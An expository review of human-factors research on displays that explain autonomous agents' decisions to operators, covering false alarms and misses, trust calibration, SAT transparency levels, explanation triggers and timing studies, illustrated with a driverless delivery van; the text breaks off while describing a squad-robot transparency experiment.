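# Displays that explain an autonomous agent's decisions, fitted to the task and to what the operator knows

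## Why correct machine decisions can look wrong, and wrong ones right

A display that explains an autonomous agent's decisions shows the operator, the person responsible for the agent, why it is doing what it does. An agent chooses its own actions towards a goal somebody has given it, and may be a robot, a driverless vehicle, a planning aid or a program built on a language model. The operator supervises the agent, works beside it or rides in it, and has to judge whether its choices are good. Most research on such displays comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and military laboratories did a good part of it.

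Suppose a driverless delivery van is two kilometres from a customer's address when it leaves the main road, which its operator believes is the shortest route, and turns into a side street. Her screen shows the turn but not the reason for it. The van may have received a report of a closure ahead, in which case the turn is correct and she would do harm by calling the van back. Or its map may be a year old, and the side street now ends at a building site. In both cases she sees only a dot leaving the route she would have chosen.

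### Four cases and what the errors cost

The van's decision is either appropriate or wrong, and the operator judges it to be one or the other. That gives four cases.

| | Operator judges it appropriate | Operator judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision is appropriate** | She lets a sound detour run | False alarm: she sends the van back towards the closure |
| **Decision is wrong** | Miss: she lets the van drive to the building site | She stops a bad detour |

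After a false alarm, the operator intervenes needlessly, takes her attention off the other vehicles in her charge, and may replace a good plan with a worse one. Over time, people who keep finding fault with a machine also stop using it. Lee and See (2004) call this disuse in *Trust in automation*, a review that much of the later work on these displays builds on. In their example, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

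Misses are the errors that lead to accidents. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In another of their cases, pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 left it in control until it crashed the aircraft. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, define misuse as overreliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Misuse and disuse describe how people rely on a system, whereas a miss or a false alarm is a single judgement of one decision, which is what a display may be able to change while the decision is still open.

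Operators can still miss a machine's errors as the machine improves. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes the paradox that the more proficient an automated component is, the more readily people rely on it even when it is wrong. As errors become rarer, operators are also less likely to be looking for one when it occurs.

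Getting operators to accept more decisions is not enough, because a display that makes every decision look reasonable will reduce false alarms but increase misses. A similar problem can occur with the signals that some automated vehicles show to pedestrians. The simulator study *External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* found that signals giving advance notice encouraged people to start crossing early, and concluded that people may rely too much on the signal and too little on the vehicle's speed and braking. Operators can rely too much on a display in the same way. Researchers who test displays therefore separate sensitivity, the operator's ability to tell wrong decisions from appropriate ones, from response bias, the operator's general readiness to object.

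An operator can rarely tell from the machine's behaviour alone which of the four cases she is in. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. This will seem sensible to her if she knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but if she understands that it is supposed to be flying back to base, she will conclude that something has gone wrong.

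### Where the misjudgement comes from

An agent sometimes bases its decision on facts that the operator doesn't know, such as the closure on the main road. The usual result is a false alarm, but a miss is likely if the unknown fact is a weakness of the agent itself. Lyons imagines that the search robot's sensors are less reliable at picking up life signs in mountainous country. An operator who knows this can send a different machine, send people on foot, or let the robot carry on, accepting that it may do the job badly. Otherwise, the operator has no reason to doubt a search that found nobody.

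In other cases the operator has all the facts but does not know how the agent weighs them. Suppose she too has seen the traffic reports, and the main road is open but slow. The van turns off because its rules put arriving within the promised hour far above keeping the distance short. She needs to know that weighting, and more facts about the traffic would not help her. The weighting is hard to guess because agents and people reason differently. Barnes and colleagues point out that an agent's picture of the world depends on formal devices such as if-then rules, probability models and optimisation procedures, while people also use rules of thumb, emotion and imagery. An operator who assumes the van reasons as she does may object to a turn that its priorities justify. She may also approve a route past a school at closing time because she assumes the van has allowed for the children, when it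 has no rule for doing so.

The remaining cause is that the operator has facts the agent lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a planning agent that has built its plan around three constraints, *x*, *y* and *z*. The operator, who has intelligence reports that the agent cannot see, knows that *z* no longer matters. If the agent shows its reasoning, she can tell it to drop *z* and plan again. If it shows only the finished plan, she may never realise that an unimportant constraint has made the plan worse.

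This error is odd because the operator knows the fact that makes the plan wrong, yet approves it anyway. For example, the van might take a toll tunnel to meet a six o'clock deadline after the customer has phoned the operator to say that any time this evening will do. The operator knows the deadline no longer applies, but nothing on her screen connects the call with the choice of tunnel.

These causes also combine. Lyons describes a robot that locates emergency zones by fusing satellite images with readings from ground sensors. The operator knows that someone has compromised the ground sensors, information the robot lacks. She can't act on it until she learns that the robot uses those sensors. Once she does, she can take over more of the navigation by hand.

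Each of these cases needs a different remedy. If the agent has a fact that the operator lacks, the display can show it. If the operator doesn't know how the agent weighs different factors, the display can show the rule or priority behind the choice, or she can learn it in training beforehand. If the operator knows more than the agent, the display has to show what the decision is based on, and she needs a way to correct it.

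### Whose knowledge sets the standard

All this assumes that we can say which decisions are appropriate. We should call a decision appropriate if it serves the shared goal, given everything the agent and operator know between them, because the obvious alternative definitions all fail.

If decisions were judged only by what the agent knew, any decision that followed correctly from its data would count as appropriate, including the toll tunnel. The operator who cancelled the tunnel because of the customer's call would then have raised a false alarm. If decisions were judged only by what the operator knew, the detour would count as wrong just because nobody had told her about the closure, and a display would have no misperception to correct. Judging by results mixes in luck, since the van's turn into the side street would still be right even if a tree fell across the street a minute later.

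Joint knowledge also limits what a display can do. A display can give the operator or the agent a fact that the other has, but it cannot help with the falling tree, which neither knew about.

The joint standard changes as either the operator or the agent learns something. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, an agent assigns a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the surveillance becomes more urgent. Under the joint standard, the original plan can stop being appropriate as soon as either the operator or the agent knows of the new urgency, even if the agent's calculation has not changed. The operator can raise the importance of timeliness and have the agent replan, or propose sending an unmanned aircraft and let the agent work out the consequences.

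The phrase "shared goal" is a problem because goals usually have several parts. Barnes and colleagues mention the military aim of taking an objective in the shortest time with the least loss of life, and facts about the terrain can't determine how much speed to trade for lives. If the operator wants cheap deliveries and the company has set the van to make punctual ones, a display can show that their priorities differ without showing that either is mistaken. A designer has to settle the trade-offs before counting any operator's judgement as an error.

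### What the operator has to go on

Human factors researchers distinguish an operator's mental model from her situation awareness. Her mental model is her picture of how the agent works, which she uses to predict and judge what it does. If she doesn't know the van's priorities, her mental model is defective and will mislead her again on other streets. Situation awareness is her grasp of what is going on now, which includes perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Not knowing about the closure is a defect of situation awareness, and one message repairs it. She needs that message even if her mental model is good, and more messages like it would not teach her how the van works.

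Transparency is the degree to which an interface lets the operator grasp the agent's intent, reasoning and expected results. Chen and colleagues' model of transparency, known as SAT, turns these three into levels of display content. Because transparency depends on what the operator can grasp, adding information to a screen can reduce it. *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* warns that information can increase uncertainty when it overloads people or is irrelevant to what they are doing, and concludes that designers must tailor its type and amount to the situation.

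An operator will never understand everything about a complex agent, and trust takes the place of the understanding she lacks. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because she has no time to engage it or because doing so isn't worth the effort. Her actions are therefore an imperfect guide to what she thinks of the agent's decision.

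Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator trusts the agent and what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Calibration is necessary, but as an average it is a fairly weak standard. Suppose 95 of the van's 100 detours are sound, and the operator knows this and accepts all 100. Her trust matches the van's record exactly, and she makes no false alarms, but she makes five misses and doesn't know which detours they were.

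Lee and See use two more terms for what she lacks, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely her trust tracks differences in the machine's capability. When it is poor, large changes in what the machine can do produce only small changes in trust. Specificity is how closely her trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An operator whose trust is specific might rely on the van in traffic but not for parking, and rely on it less than usual while rain is obscuring its cameras. Specificity is the part of calibration that matters for judging single decisions, and a display can support it with information that is updated moment by moment, which a reliability figure in the manual cannot provide.

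What should such trust rest on? Lee and See distinguish three bases:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, now and in the past: its reliability, predictability and ability. For the van, this is its record of arrivals.
- **Process** is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals. This covers the way the van chooses between roads.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent. A van designed for dry city streets gives little ground for trust on a snowbound farm track.

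People infer from a machine's good record that its method is sound, or estimate from its method how well it will perform. They trust it less when what they observe contradicts those inferences. Lee and See add that trust based on understanding motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone, but this finding comes from research on close personal relationships, and applying it to machines is an assumption.

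For the operator watching the turn, process is the most useful of these. She can learn from the record that most detours are fine, and from the purpose that the van is in its proper territory, but only the process gives her a reason for this turn that she can check. A little experimental evidence supports giving people reasons. Lyons describes a study in which participants used an unreliable tool to find targets in pictures of woodland. Their trust dropped after errors, and it recovered faster when the experimenters had explained why the tool failed. However, people can regain trust in a tool without getting any better at spotting its errors.

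### The claim that tailored displays can help

*Communicating intent to develop shared situation awareness and engender trust* (Schaefer, Straub and colleagues, 2017) is said to claim that existing displays, suitably tailored, can reduce misperceptions of an agent's behaviour. If so, designers may not need to invent a new kind of display. Neither the attribution nor the evidence for the claim has been confirmed. Barnes and colleagues, whose report shares an author with the article, describe it as reviewing the importance of intent for driverless cars. They also cite it for the suggestion that human-like gaze, expression and speech might encourage trust. They do not mention an experiment from it showing that operators misjudged fewer decisions with a tailored display than with an ordinary one. Until such a comparison supports the claim, it is best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

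Barnes and colleagues argue that in a moving car, a display of intent that suggests an immediate action may lead the driver to intervene when she should not, or to change from passenger to driver too slowly to prevent an accident. They would rather show her the traffic and pedestrians ahead and leave split-second responses to the machine. They did not measure this effect, but if they are right, an explanatory display can itself cause false alarms.

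The claim is also unclear about whose knowledge the tailoring should follow. It could be the operator's knowledge of how the agent decides, in which case the designer finds out what she understands about how the van chooses its roads, and the display supplies the rest. It could also be the machine's knowledge of how she decides, in which case the system keeps some record of what she is trying to do, what she has seen and how busy she is, and adapts what it shows. The phrase "shared situation awareness" in the article's title would suit either reading.

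Lyons makes nearly the same distinction. His term "robot-to-human transparency" covers what the system conveys about itself, such as its purpose, current task, method of analysis and assessment of its surroundings. "Robot-of-human transparency" covers what the system has inferred about the people, including who is responsible for which task and whether someone is overloaded or tired, and requires the system to show them those inferences. Chen and colleagues report a working example of the second kind. A simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad displayed its own plans next to what it had inferred the soldiers were doing, so a soldier could see when the inference was wrong. Soldiers could not yet correct it through the display, but the researchers planned to add controls for that.

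To make a useful display, a designer needs to know both what the operator already knows and why the agent acted. An operator in her first week may need to learn that the van puts punctuality above distance, while a colleague with two years' experience needs only the word "closure". Either the designer in advance or the system as it runs must estimate what each of them already knows. But that estimate doesn't help if nobody can find out from the agent why the van turned. In the case of the customer's telephone call, the van also has to find out something that only she knows.

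The system can also be wrong about what the operator knows. If the van's software wrongly assumes that she has read the closure report, it will leave out the one fact she is missing, and she will call the van back. That is a good reason to show the assumption on the screen, where she can correct it.

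## Predicting which decisions the operator will misjudge

An autonomous delivery van makes hundreds of decisions a day, and its operator doesn't need most of them explained. The designer starts by listing the decisions the operator is likely to misjudge and choosing whether to explain each one before the van acts, while it acts, or only if the operator asks.

Much of the work on predicting misjudgments starts from surprise. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (2018), Gervasio, Myers and colleagues say the idea came to them while they were developing autonomous agents at the research institute SRI International. When an agent suddenly turned away from its destination, they would assume something was wrong with it, then look further and find that it had a good reason, such as a new event or a more urgent task. An operator who knows the software less well than its developers will probably raise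 more of these false alarms. Gervasio and colleagues argue that the agent should anticipate such surprises and explain itself before it acts.

People are more likely to want an explanation when a robot surprises them. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) gave 33 people written scenarios about a kitchen robot that did something odd, such as driving to the dishwasher when its owner had asked it to collect cups from the table. The participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain. Across 120 ratings, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3.

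But an operator can want an explanation for a decision without misjudging it. The robot's route may puzzle her even though she assumes there is a good reason for it. She can also misjudge a decision that did not surprise her. If the van follows its usual street towards a new building site, nothing looks odd until it stops. Surprise is a reasonable guide to false alarms, but the designer needs another way to find the misses.

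### Seven triggers for an explanation

An agent would need a full model of its operator's beliefs to predict exactly what will surprise the operator. Gervasio and colleagues use a simpler substitute called expectation norms, which describe what a sensible teammate with the same goal would expect the agent to do. They list seven ways an agent can violate these expectations, each of which triggers an explanation. The last column of the table applies these seven to the van.

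| Trigger | What the operator expects | What the explanation supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The agent will do what it did before in similar situations | An admission that the action is unusual, with the reason | The van skips its usual depot stop because its battery is overheating |
| Unusual situation | Normal operation | A description of the unusual situation | It pulls onto the pavement to let an ambulance through |
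| Limit of human knowledge | The agent has the same information as she has | The information or criterion that decided the matter | It leaves the main road because of a closure she has not heard about |
| Preference violation | The agent will keep to the preferences it was given | An admission that it is breaking one, with the reason | It uses a street she told it to avoid, because the alternative has flooded |
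| Indistinguishable effects | The agent will take the obvious action | The news that another option is just as good | It delivers the second parcel first, which takes no longer |
| Plan deviation | The agent will follow its plan | The new plan and the reason for it | It turns back for a collection that has just come in |
| Indirect trajectory | The agent will move towards its goal | The real goal and how the agent means to reach it | It drives away from the customer to charge first |

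An agent can easily detect some of these. It stores its preferences as data, so it can check whether it is about to violate one, as when a drone enters a no-fly zone to escape dangerous winds. For unusual situations, it can count how often the conditions behind an action have occurred and explain the action if they are rarer than a chosen frequency. Historical deviations take more work, because the agent has to search its logs for similar situations and someone has to define which situations count as similar.

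One difficulty with plan deviations is that the operator may never have seen the plan. Gervasio and colleagues suggest assuming that she expects inertia, with the agent continuing toward the same target. If the agent changes course for a target that is new to her, naming the target may be enough. If it has reordered targets she already knew about, she also needs the reason. In their example, a drone rescues Group 5 before Group 4 because the fire near Group 5 is growing faster than expected. To check for an indirect trajectory, the agent similarly compares its real destination with the one an observer would infer from its heading.

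When options have indistinguishable effects, the agent has no strong reason to give for its choice. It can find these cases by looking for options that require very different actions but lead to nearly the same result. The honest explanation is then that the operator's choice would have been as good, so she also learns that she can overrule the agent without making the result worse.

The limits of human knowledge are probably the hardest to detect, since the agent has to work out which of its information the operator lacks. Gervasio and colleagues point to Google Maps, which to some extent does this already when it suggests an odd route and adds that it is the best one in current traffic. The software has no way to check whether the driver has already heard about the traffic, so it explains the route as if she hasn't. If the message is short, it takes little time to read even when she has.

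One decision can set off several triggers. The van's turn into the side street departs from its plan, takes it away from the customer and depends on a closure report that the operator has not seen. A message that only announced a change of plan would repeat what she can see on the map. The designer should write the message around the closure, because knowing about it would change the operator's judgement.

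Gervasio and colleagues drew their list from their own experience with agents rather than from a count of operators' errors, and they do not claim that it is complete. A more important gap than any missing row is that every row describes a sound decision that looks wrong. A van that keeps to its plan and drives to the building site sets off none of the triggers. The triggers also leave out facts that only the operator knows, such as the customer's call.

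### Inform, reconcile and prime

Gervasio and colleagues distinguish three purposes for explanations, and all seven triggers call for the second. The first is to inform, by answering plain questions such as where the agent is going and how it plans to get there. This is most useful early on, when the operator is still learning how the agent decides. The second is to reconcile, when the operator's expectations have been broken, by answering questions like "Why did you do Y instead of Z?" The third is to prime the operator to help. The agent asks for assistance and tells her why it needs it, for example because it has little confidence in its best option and needs her to confirm or override it.

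Of the purposes of explanation, priming does the most to prevent misses, because it draws attention to a decision that looks ordinary but may be wrong. Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, likewise count the agent's own uncertainty as a trigger for explanation, and want the agent to explain why its decision might not deserve trust. This only works if the agent can detect its uncertainty, and the van with the old map registers no uncertainty about the street.

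An explanation meant to reconcile can also help here if it comes early enough. Gervasio and colleagues imagine a firefighting drone that announces it will divert to a fire that is growing unexpectedly fast. The announcement spares the operator a surprise and lets her disagree, in which case she can keep the drone on its original target and send a different one to the fire.

Gervasio and colleagues offer very little evidence for explaining decisions in advance. In mid-2017 they showed four people snapshots of an invented scenario in which drones fought fires and rescued groups of people. In the baseline condition, participants saw the drones' assignments and the state of every known fire and group, and could ask basic questions. In the other condition, pop-up messages also explained some decisions beforehand. All four participants found the messages useful, one of them particularly for anything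 "counterintuitive or represented a big change". But the study was small and did not count right and wrong judgements, so it shows only that the messages did not annoy these participants.

The participants' questions may be more useful to a designer than their approval. Every participant wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities. They expected the drones to deal with every target eventually, and strongly preferred saving people to putting out fires. A drone that abandoned a small fire for good, or fought a large one while a group of people waited for rescue, would have gone against their expectations.

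### Asking operators what they expect

A designer can check the assumptions behind such a list by asking operators to predict the agent. She stops a simulation or a recording just before the van makes a choice, asks the operator what it will do next and why, then plays the decision and asks whether it was right. The answers sort the decisions into four groups:

- If the operator expected something else and the decision is appropriate, a false alarm is likely. The explanation should supply whatever she was missing.
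- If she expected exactly this and the decision is wrong, she will probably miss the error. The display has to draw her attention to the weak point, such as the age of the map.
- If she expected something else and the decision is wrong, her surprise is doing its job. A persuasive explanation here could lead her to drop a correct objection.
- If she expected an appropriate decision, she can do without an explanation.

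Measuring only the operator's surprise would identify the decisions she did not expect, but not which of them were mistakes. It would also miss the mistakes she expected.

The test also records what the operator expected instead, which an agent often cannot guess. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues imagine a household robot that puts a birthday cake out on the patio. Its owner asks why. The robot could truthfully answer that the cake has to stay cool, but she already knows that. She wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge, and the reason is that it doesn't fit. Unless she mentions the fridge, the robot has to ask or work out which alternative she had in mind. A designer who has collected operators' predictions already has a list of likely alternatives.

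An operator can predict a vehicle's route by drawing it on a map. *Evaluating path planning in human-robot teams* (Perelman, Mueller and Schaefer, 2017) describes ALCAMP, an algorithm that compares a person's route with a machine's. It joins the two paths into a polygon and uses the polygon's area to measure the difference between them, so identical routes score zero. Earlier studies had used ALCAMP to measure errors, infer how people choose routes and test their memory of routes.

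In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020), ten civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory drew the route they thought a robotic combat vehicle would take. On some trials the screen showed only a line joining the start to the destination, and on others the vehicle's full planned route. The area between the drawn and real routes averaged 6,866 map squares, each three metres across, with the simple line and 1,195 with the full route.

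Participants were bound to do best with the full route, since they only had to copy it. The researchers therefore attributed the remaining error, about 1,200 squares, to drawing. Only error above that amount reflects a failure to predict the vehicle. The result for the simple line measures how far operators' predictions were from the vehicle's actual route before anyone improved the display.

However, the area between two routes is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. If the van takes a parallel street 100 metres away for two kilometres, the routes enclose 200,000 square metres, but operators may not care. A short cut past a school may worry them even though it encloses very little area. Designers can use the area to find where routes differ, but they have to ask operators which of those differences would worry them.

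The operator and the van may also choose different routes without either being wrong. The Army report describes earlier work in which people and route-planning software settled on between two and six types of solution to the same problem, each reasonable under some set of priorities. A designer can find out whether operators lack a fact or weigh the facts differently by changing what they know. *Quantifying human decision-making* (Schaefer, 2018) compared the paths people planned with known and with unknown information. If operators redraw their route to match the van's after hearing of the closure, they were missing a fact. If they don't, the disagreement is more likely to be about priorities.

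The Army researchers also tested directly whether participants could tell which priority had produced a finished route. The options were ease of movement, electronic threats, physical threats such as roadside bombs, or all threats together. Participants judged 44 routes from the map alone, then judged the same routes again with a display of how each scored on every consideration. Their accuracy improved by about 16% on average, and nine of the ten did better. Because everyone did the map-only round first, practice on the same routes may explain part of the gain. The map-only round is more useful to a designer choosing what to explain, because it shows which routes' reasons people guess wrongly.

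Collecting people's questions is a looser method. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) placed people in six simulated drives, two of them uneventful, two with a near-crash and two with a crash. They could question what looked like an automatic assistant, but a hidden researcher answered from prepared facts about each drive. Questions show what passengers know they are missing, but are less likely to reveal a mistake by the car that passengers overlooked, because someone who thinks the car is doing well has little reason to query it.

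### Predicting surprise while the agent runs

Tests before deployment cannot cover every street, so some researchers have tried to let the agent predict, while it operates, which of its actions will surprise the user. Wang and colleagues propose a simple method in which the robot keeps, for each action, a list of the actions its user expects next, such as going through a door after opening it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it. A robot that starts with empty lists will explain everything once, and one with several users can keep separate lists for each.

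The method uses few computing resources, but it stores only actions, not the reasons for them. Once the van has explained that it turned into a side street because of a closure, it would treat the next such turn as expected, even if the reason had changed. Wang and colleagues ran their method in a simulated household and did not test whether it picks the moments that surprise people.

*Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* (Reitter, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes a more ambitious attempt, which used ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought on a computer, to predict the path an operator would plan for a robot. Standard route-planning software searches for the shortest workable path. The simulated operator instead repeatedly picks the straight segment that brings the robot closest to its goal, and backtracks if it gets stuck. When the robot's real path differs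 from the simulated one, the system treats this as a possible surprise to the operator and gives a spoken explanation. For example, the robot might report that it has seen broken glass and planned a path around it.

The operator can check an explanation like that by looking at the video feed to see whether there is any glass. That makes it safer than a general assurance, because the message could expose an error as well as justify a good decision.

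The path model predated this use, and the researchers had already compared it with the paths of people who controlled 4, 8 or 12 simulated search-and-rescue robots. They still had to show that it could choose when to explain. Their experiment had four conditions: no explanations, explanations on request, a continuous detailed commentary, and explanations only when the model predicted surprise. Participants had to watch the robot while doing a second task that drew their eyes away. Reitter and colleagues expected people to do best at both tasks with the selective explanations, but the experiment was still running when they wrote, so they reported no results.

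They also planned a second experiment in which one of the robots would avoid broken glass, which it could safely cross, and try to drive through water, which it could not. An operator who found the robot's explanations agreeable might trust it more and correct it less.

Even an accurate path model would not quite predict surprise, because some unexpected decisions surprise people more than others. Foster and Keane (2013) propose that events are more surprising when they are harder to explain. In their experiments, people rated surprising outcomes as less surprising when they were of a more familiar kind. On this account, a small swerve on an empty road will surprise the operator, but a long detour around visible roadworks may not. She can also settle on an explanation too quickly. If she sees traffic cones and assumes they explain the van's turn, she won't be surprised and won't check the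 map.

### Before, during or on request

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) classifies explanations by whether their time, *t*ₑ, is before (*t*ₑ < *t*ₓ), during (*t*ₑ = *t*ₓ) or after (*t*ₑ > *t*ₓ) the time of the event, *t*ₓ. Whether the agent explains unprompted or waits for the operator to ask is a separate choice. In practice, operators usually ask late, when something has already puzzled them.

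*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested these options on 32 people in a driving simulator. The automated car explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, explained it and asked for the driver's approval, or gave no explanation. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, but anxiety and mental workload did not differ. The higher trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. Four earlier driving studies reviewed in the paper also suggest that explaining first works better. In three of them, the explanation came before the action and had some good effects. In the fourth, it followed a request for the driver to take over, and trust did not rise significantly, although drivers felt they understood the system better. These studies varied the content of the explanation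 as well as its timing, so the 2019 paper's direct comparison is better evidence.

Explanations given on request don't interrupt the operator, but she has to realise that she needs one. Krause and Vossen argue that an agent that waits for questions will miss many occasions when it should explain, and suggest that it watch for signs of confusion such as lowered eyebrows, a wandering gaze or an "um". They did not test this, and a calm operator who has misread the situation would show none of these signs.

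The newest timing experiment, *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), deals directly with interruption. In it, 41 people wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in the passenger seat of a driverless car. On one set of rides, the car spoke immediately about every event. On the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how much the event mattered and what the passenger was doing. For instance, it stayed silent about a pedestrian when the passenger was watching the road, and held back news of a later arrival until a break in her phone task. The researchers fixed these choices beforehand.

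On seven-point scales, the selective policy reduced perceived interruption from 3.71 to 2.14, but it also reduced perceived usefulness from 4.51 to 3.71. Trust stayed at about 4.95. Passengers found delayed messages less disruptive and better judged than immediate ones, with no significant loss of usefulness. But in the pedestrian event, silence lowered perceived usefulness from 4.71 to 2.39, even though passengers could see the pedestrian for themselves.

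Some participants wanted the message as proof that the car had detected the event. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." That is a good reason to announce even visible events, because passengers can't tell from inside whether the car stopped for a pedestrian or just happened to stop near one. People who trusted automated vehicles less beforehand were also less satisfied with the selective policy. Hamid and colleagues suggest giving a short acknowledgement immediately and the details later or not at all.

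Their study is a limited guide to timing. Each event received only one treatment under the selective policy, so the effect of waiting can't be separated from the effect of the kind of event. More importantly, the passengers rated the messages and did not have to tell good driving from bad. A delay that passengers like could still leave an operator without the fact she needs when she decides whether to step in.

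Research on robots that offer practical help gives another reason to be wary of ratings. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a coloured tower from memory. Help from a robot made them slower, yet 67% preferred the robot that helped without waiting for a request. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), people with experience of robots solved one puzzle in less than half the time with a robot that took the initiative, but rated it less intelligent than one that reacted to them. These studies tested help rather than explanations, but designers who time explanations by asking people what they like may run into the same mismatch between preference and performance.

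### Weighing the interruption

The trade-off can be written as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the operator would misjudge a sound decision without an explanation, *q* the chance that the explanation would put her right, *L* the cost of the misjudgement and *c* the cost of the interruption. The message is worth sending if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that calling the van back needlessly wastes ten minutes, that a message prevents half of these errors (*q* = 0.5), and that reading it takes 15 seconds. The message then saves time on average if *p*, the share of operators who would misjudge the turn without it, is more than 5%. The designer can estimate *p* roughly from prediction tests, but needs a trial with the display itself to measure *q*.

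Interruptions take up more of the operator's time as the number of agents grows. An operator with 20 vans, each sending three messages an hour, would spend a quarter of her time reading, and would probably start to ignore the messages. Gervasio and colleagues point out that explaining decisions in advance also saves time, because the operator has fewer questions to ask. That saving depends on choosing the right decisions to explain.

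Explaining a wrong decision can do more harm than good, because a plausible explanation may persuade the operator to accept a decision they would have correctly objected to. The agent usually can't identify its wrong decisions, so the designer can't switch off the explanations for only those. But she can include in each message a fact that the operator can check, such as the source and time of the closure report.

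The timing then depends on how long the operator has to act. A message about the turn should reach her before the junction, while she can still stop the van and before she has called it back by mistake. News that a parcel will be ten minutes late can wait until she has dealt with another van. If the van delivers two parcels in an unexpected order and this does no harm, the display need not show the explanation until she asks for it.

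## Choosing what the display shows

A designer who knows which decisions operators misjudge still has to choose what to tell them. When the van turns into the side street, the screen could show its new route, the closure that caused the turn, or the new time of arrival. Each would correct a different mistake, and an operator with 20 vans can't read all three every time a van changes route.

Most experiments on this choice use the SAT model, which sorts what a display can show about an agent into three levels. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goal and plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

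The SAT levels are based on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which understanding depends on perceiving, and foreseeing depends on understanding. The SAT levels depend less on one another, so a display can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest, for example, that an operator who has to decide quickly may need only the proposed action and the predicted result.

### One turn at each level

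Suppose the van has a parcel to deliver by 3:00 and turns off the main road into Park Street. The table shows what each level would add to the operator's screen.

| Content | What the screen adds |
|---|---|
| Level 1: state and plan | "On the way to 14 Mill Lane, now via Park Street", with the new route on the map |
| Level 2: reasons and constraints | "Main road closed at the bridge (city traffic report). Delivery due by 3:00" |
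| Level 3: predicted result | "Arrival 2:50. If the van waits for the bridge to reopen: 3:20" |
| Level 3: uncertainty | "Map of Park Street is a year old. Arrival between 2:45 and 3:10" |

Level 1 corrects mistakes about what the van is doing. An operator who sees only a moving dot may think the van is lost or has given up on the delivery, and the new route shows her that neither is true. The display can also show a plan before the agent carries it out. Chen and colleagues describe FLEX-IT, a prototype control screen for unmanned vehicles, which draws a possible path as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms the plan. But a route that ends at a building site can look just as good on the map as one that ends at the customer's door. Unless the operator knows the street, seeing the plan won't help her judge whether it is good.

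Level 2 gives her grounds for that decision. If she hasn't heard about the closure, she learns of it, and if she thought the van should keep the distance short, she learns that the deadline comes first. Either can prevent a false alarm. Level 2 can also prevent a miss like the one with the toll tunnel, because "Delivery due by 3:00" shows her that the van is working to a deadline the customer may have dropped.

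Lines on a map can mark a no-fly zone or impassable ground, but they don't suit abstract constraints such as fuel or equipment. Chen and colleagues describe two ideas from the designers Kilgore and Voshell for showing these. The first is to enlarge the icons of the vehicles that can reach a target soonest and fade those that lack the right equipment, so an operator can see at a glance why the agent didn't send the nearest vehicle. The second is to draw the fuel supply as a grid of blocks and colour the blocks that a plan would use. If the plan would take the vehicle below its refuelling line, the blocks beyond the line turn red.

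However, a list of reasons contains only what the agent considered. If the van has no rule about schools, the screen won't mention the school on its route, and the operator may not notice the omission. A display can show some of these gaps. Chen and colleagues describe one design, for a robot that travels with soldiers, in which a blue icon of a phone mast means that the robot needs more information about signal strength. Such an icon works for gaps the designers foresaw. Designers could also show the same list of considerations every time and mark the ones that played no part in the decision.

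Level 3 lets the operator compare the predicted result with her goal even if she can't follow the reasoning. An arrival time of 2:50 reassures an operator who feared the detour would make the parcel late, and a predicted toll of £12 warns one who wants cheap deliveries. But the van bases its predictions on the same data as its plan. If the map is wrong, the arrival time will be wrong too, and a precise figure may make the bad detour look better. The uncertainty information in level 3 can warn her of this if the van has some sign that the map may be wrong, such as its date.

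The levels have no sharp boundaries. Chen and colleagues list the agent's past performance under both reasons and predictions, and experimenters have divided the content between the levels in different ways. Two displays that reach level 3 may therefore show different things, which makes their results harder to compare.

### Understanding what a robot is doing

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the levels on a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. They randomly assigned 45 college students to three groups of 15. The students answered questions about a small vehicle icon as they watched it move through six scenarios.

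The first group's display showed only the current state of four resources: perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication. Each had an icon that turned green, yellow or red. The second group's display added coloured zones for shelling, communications and terrain, with red for hazards and green for conditions that would help the robot. The third group also saw how certain the information about each zone was and the predicted state of the resources at the end of the route.

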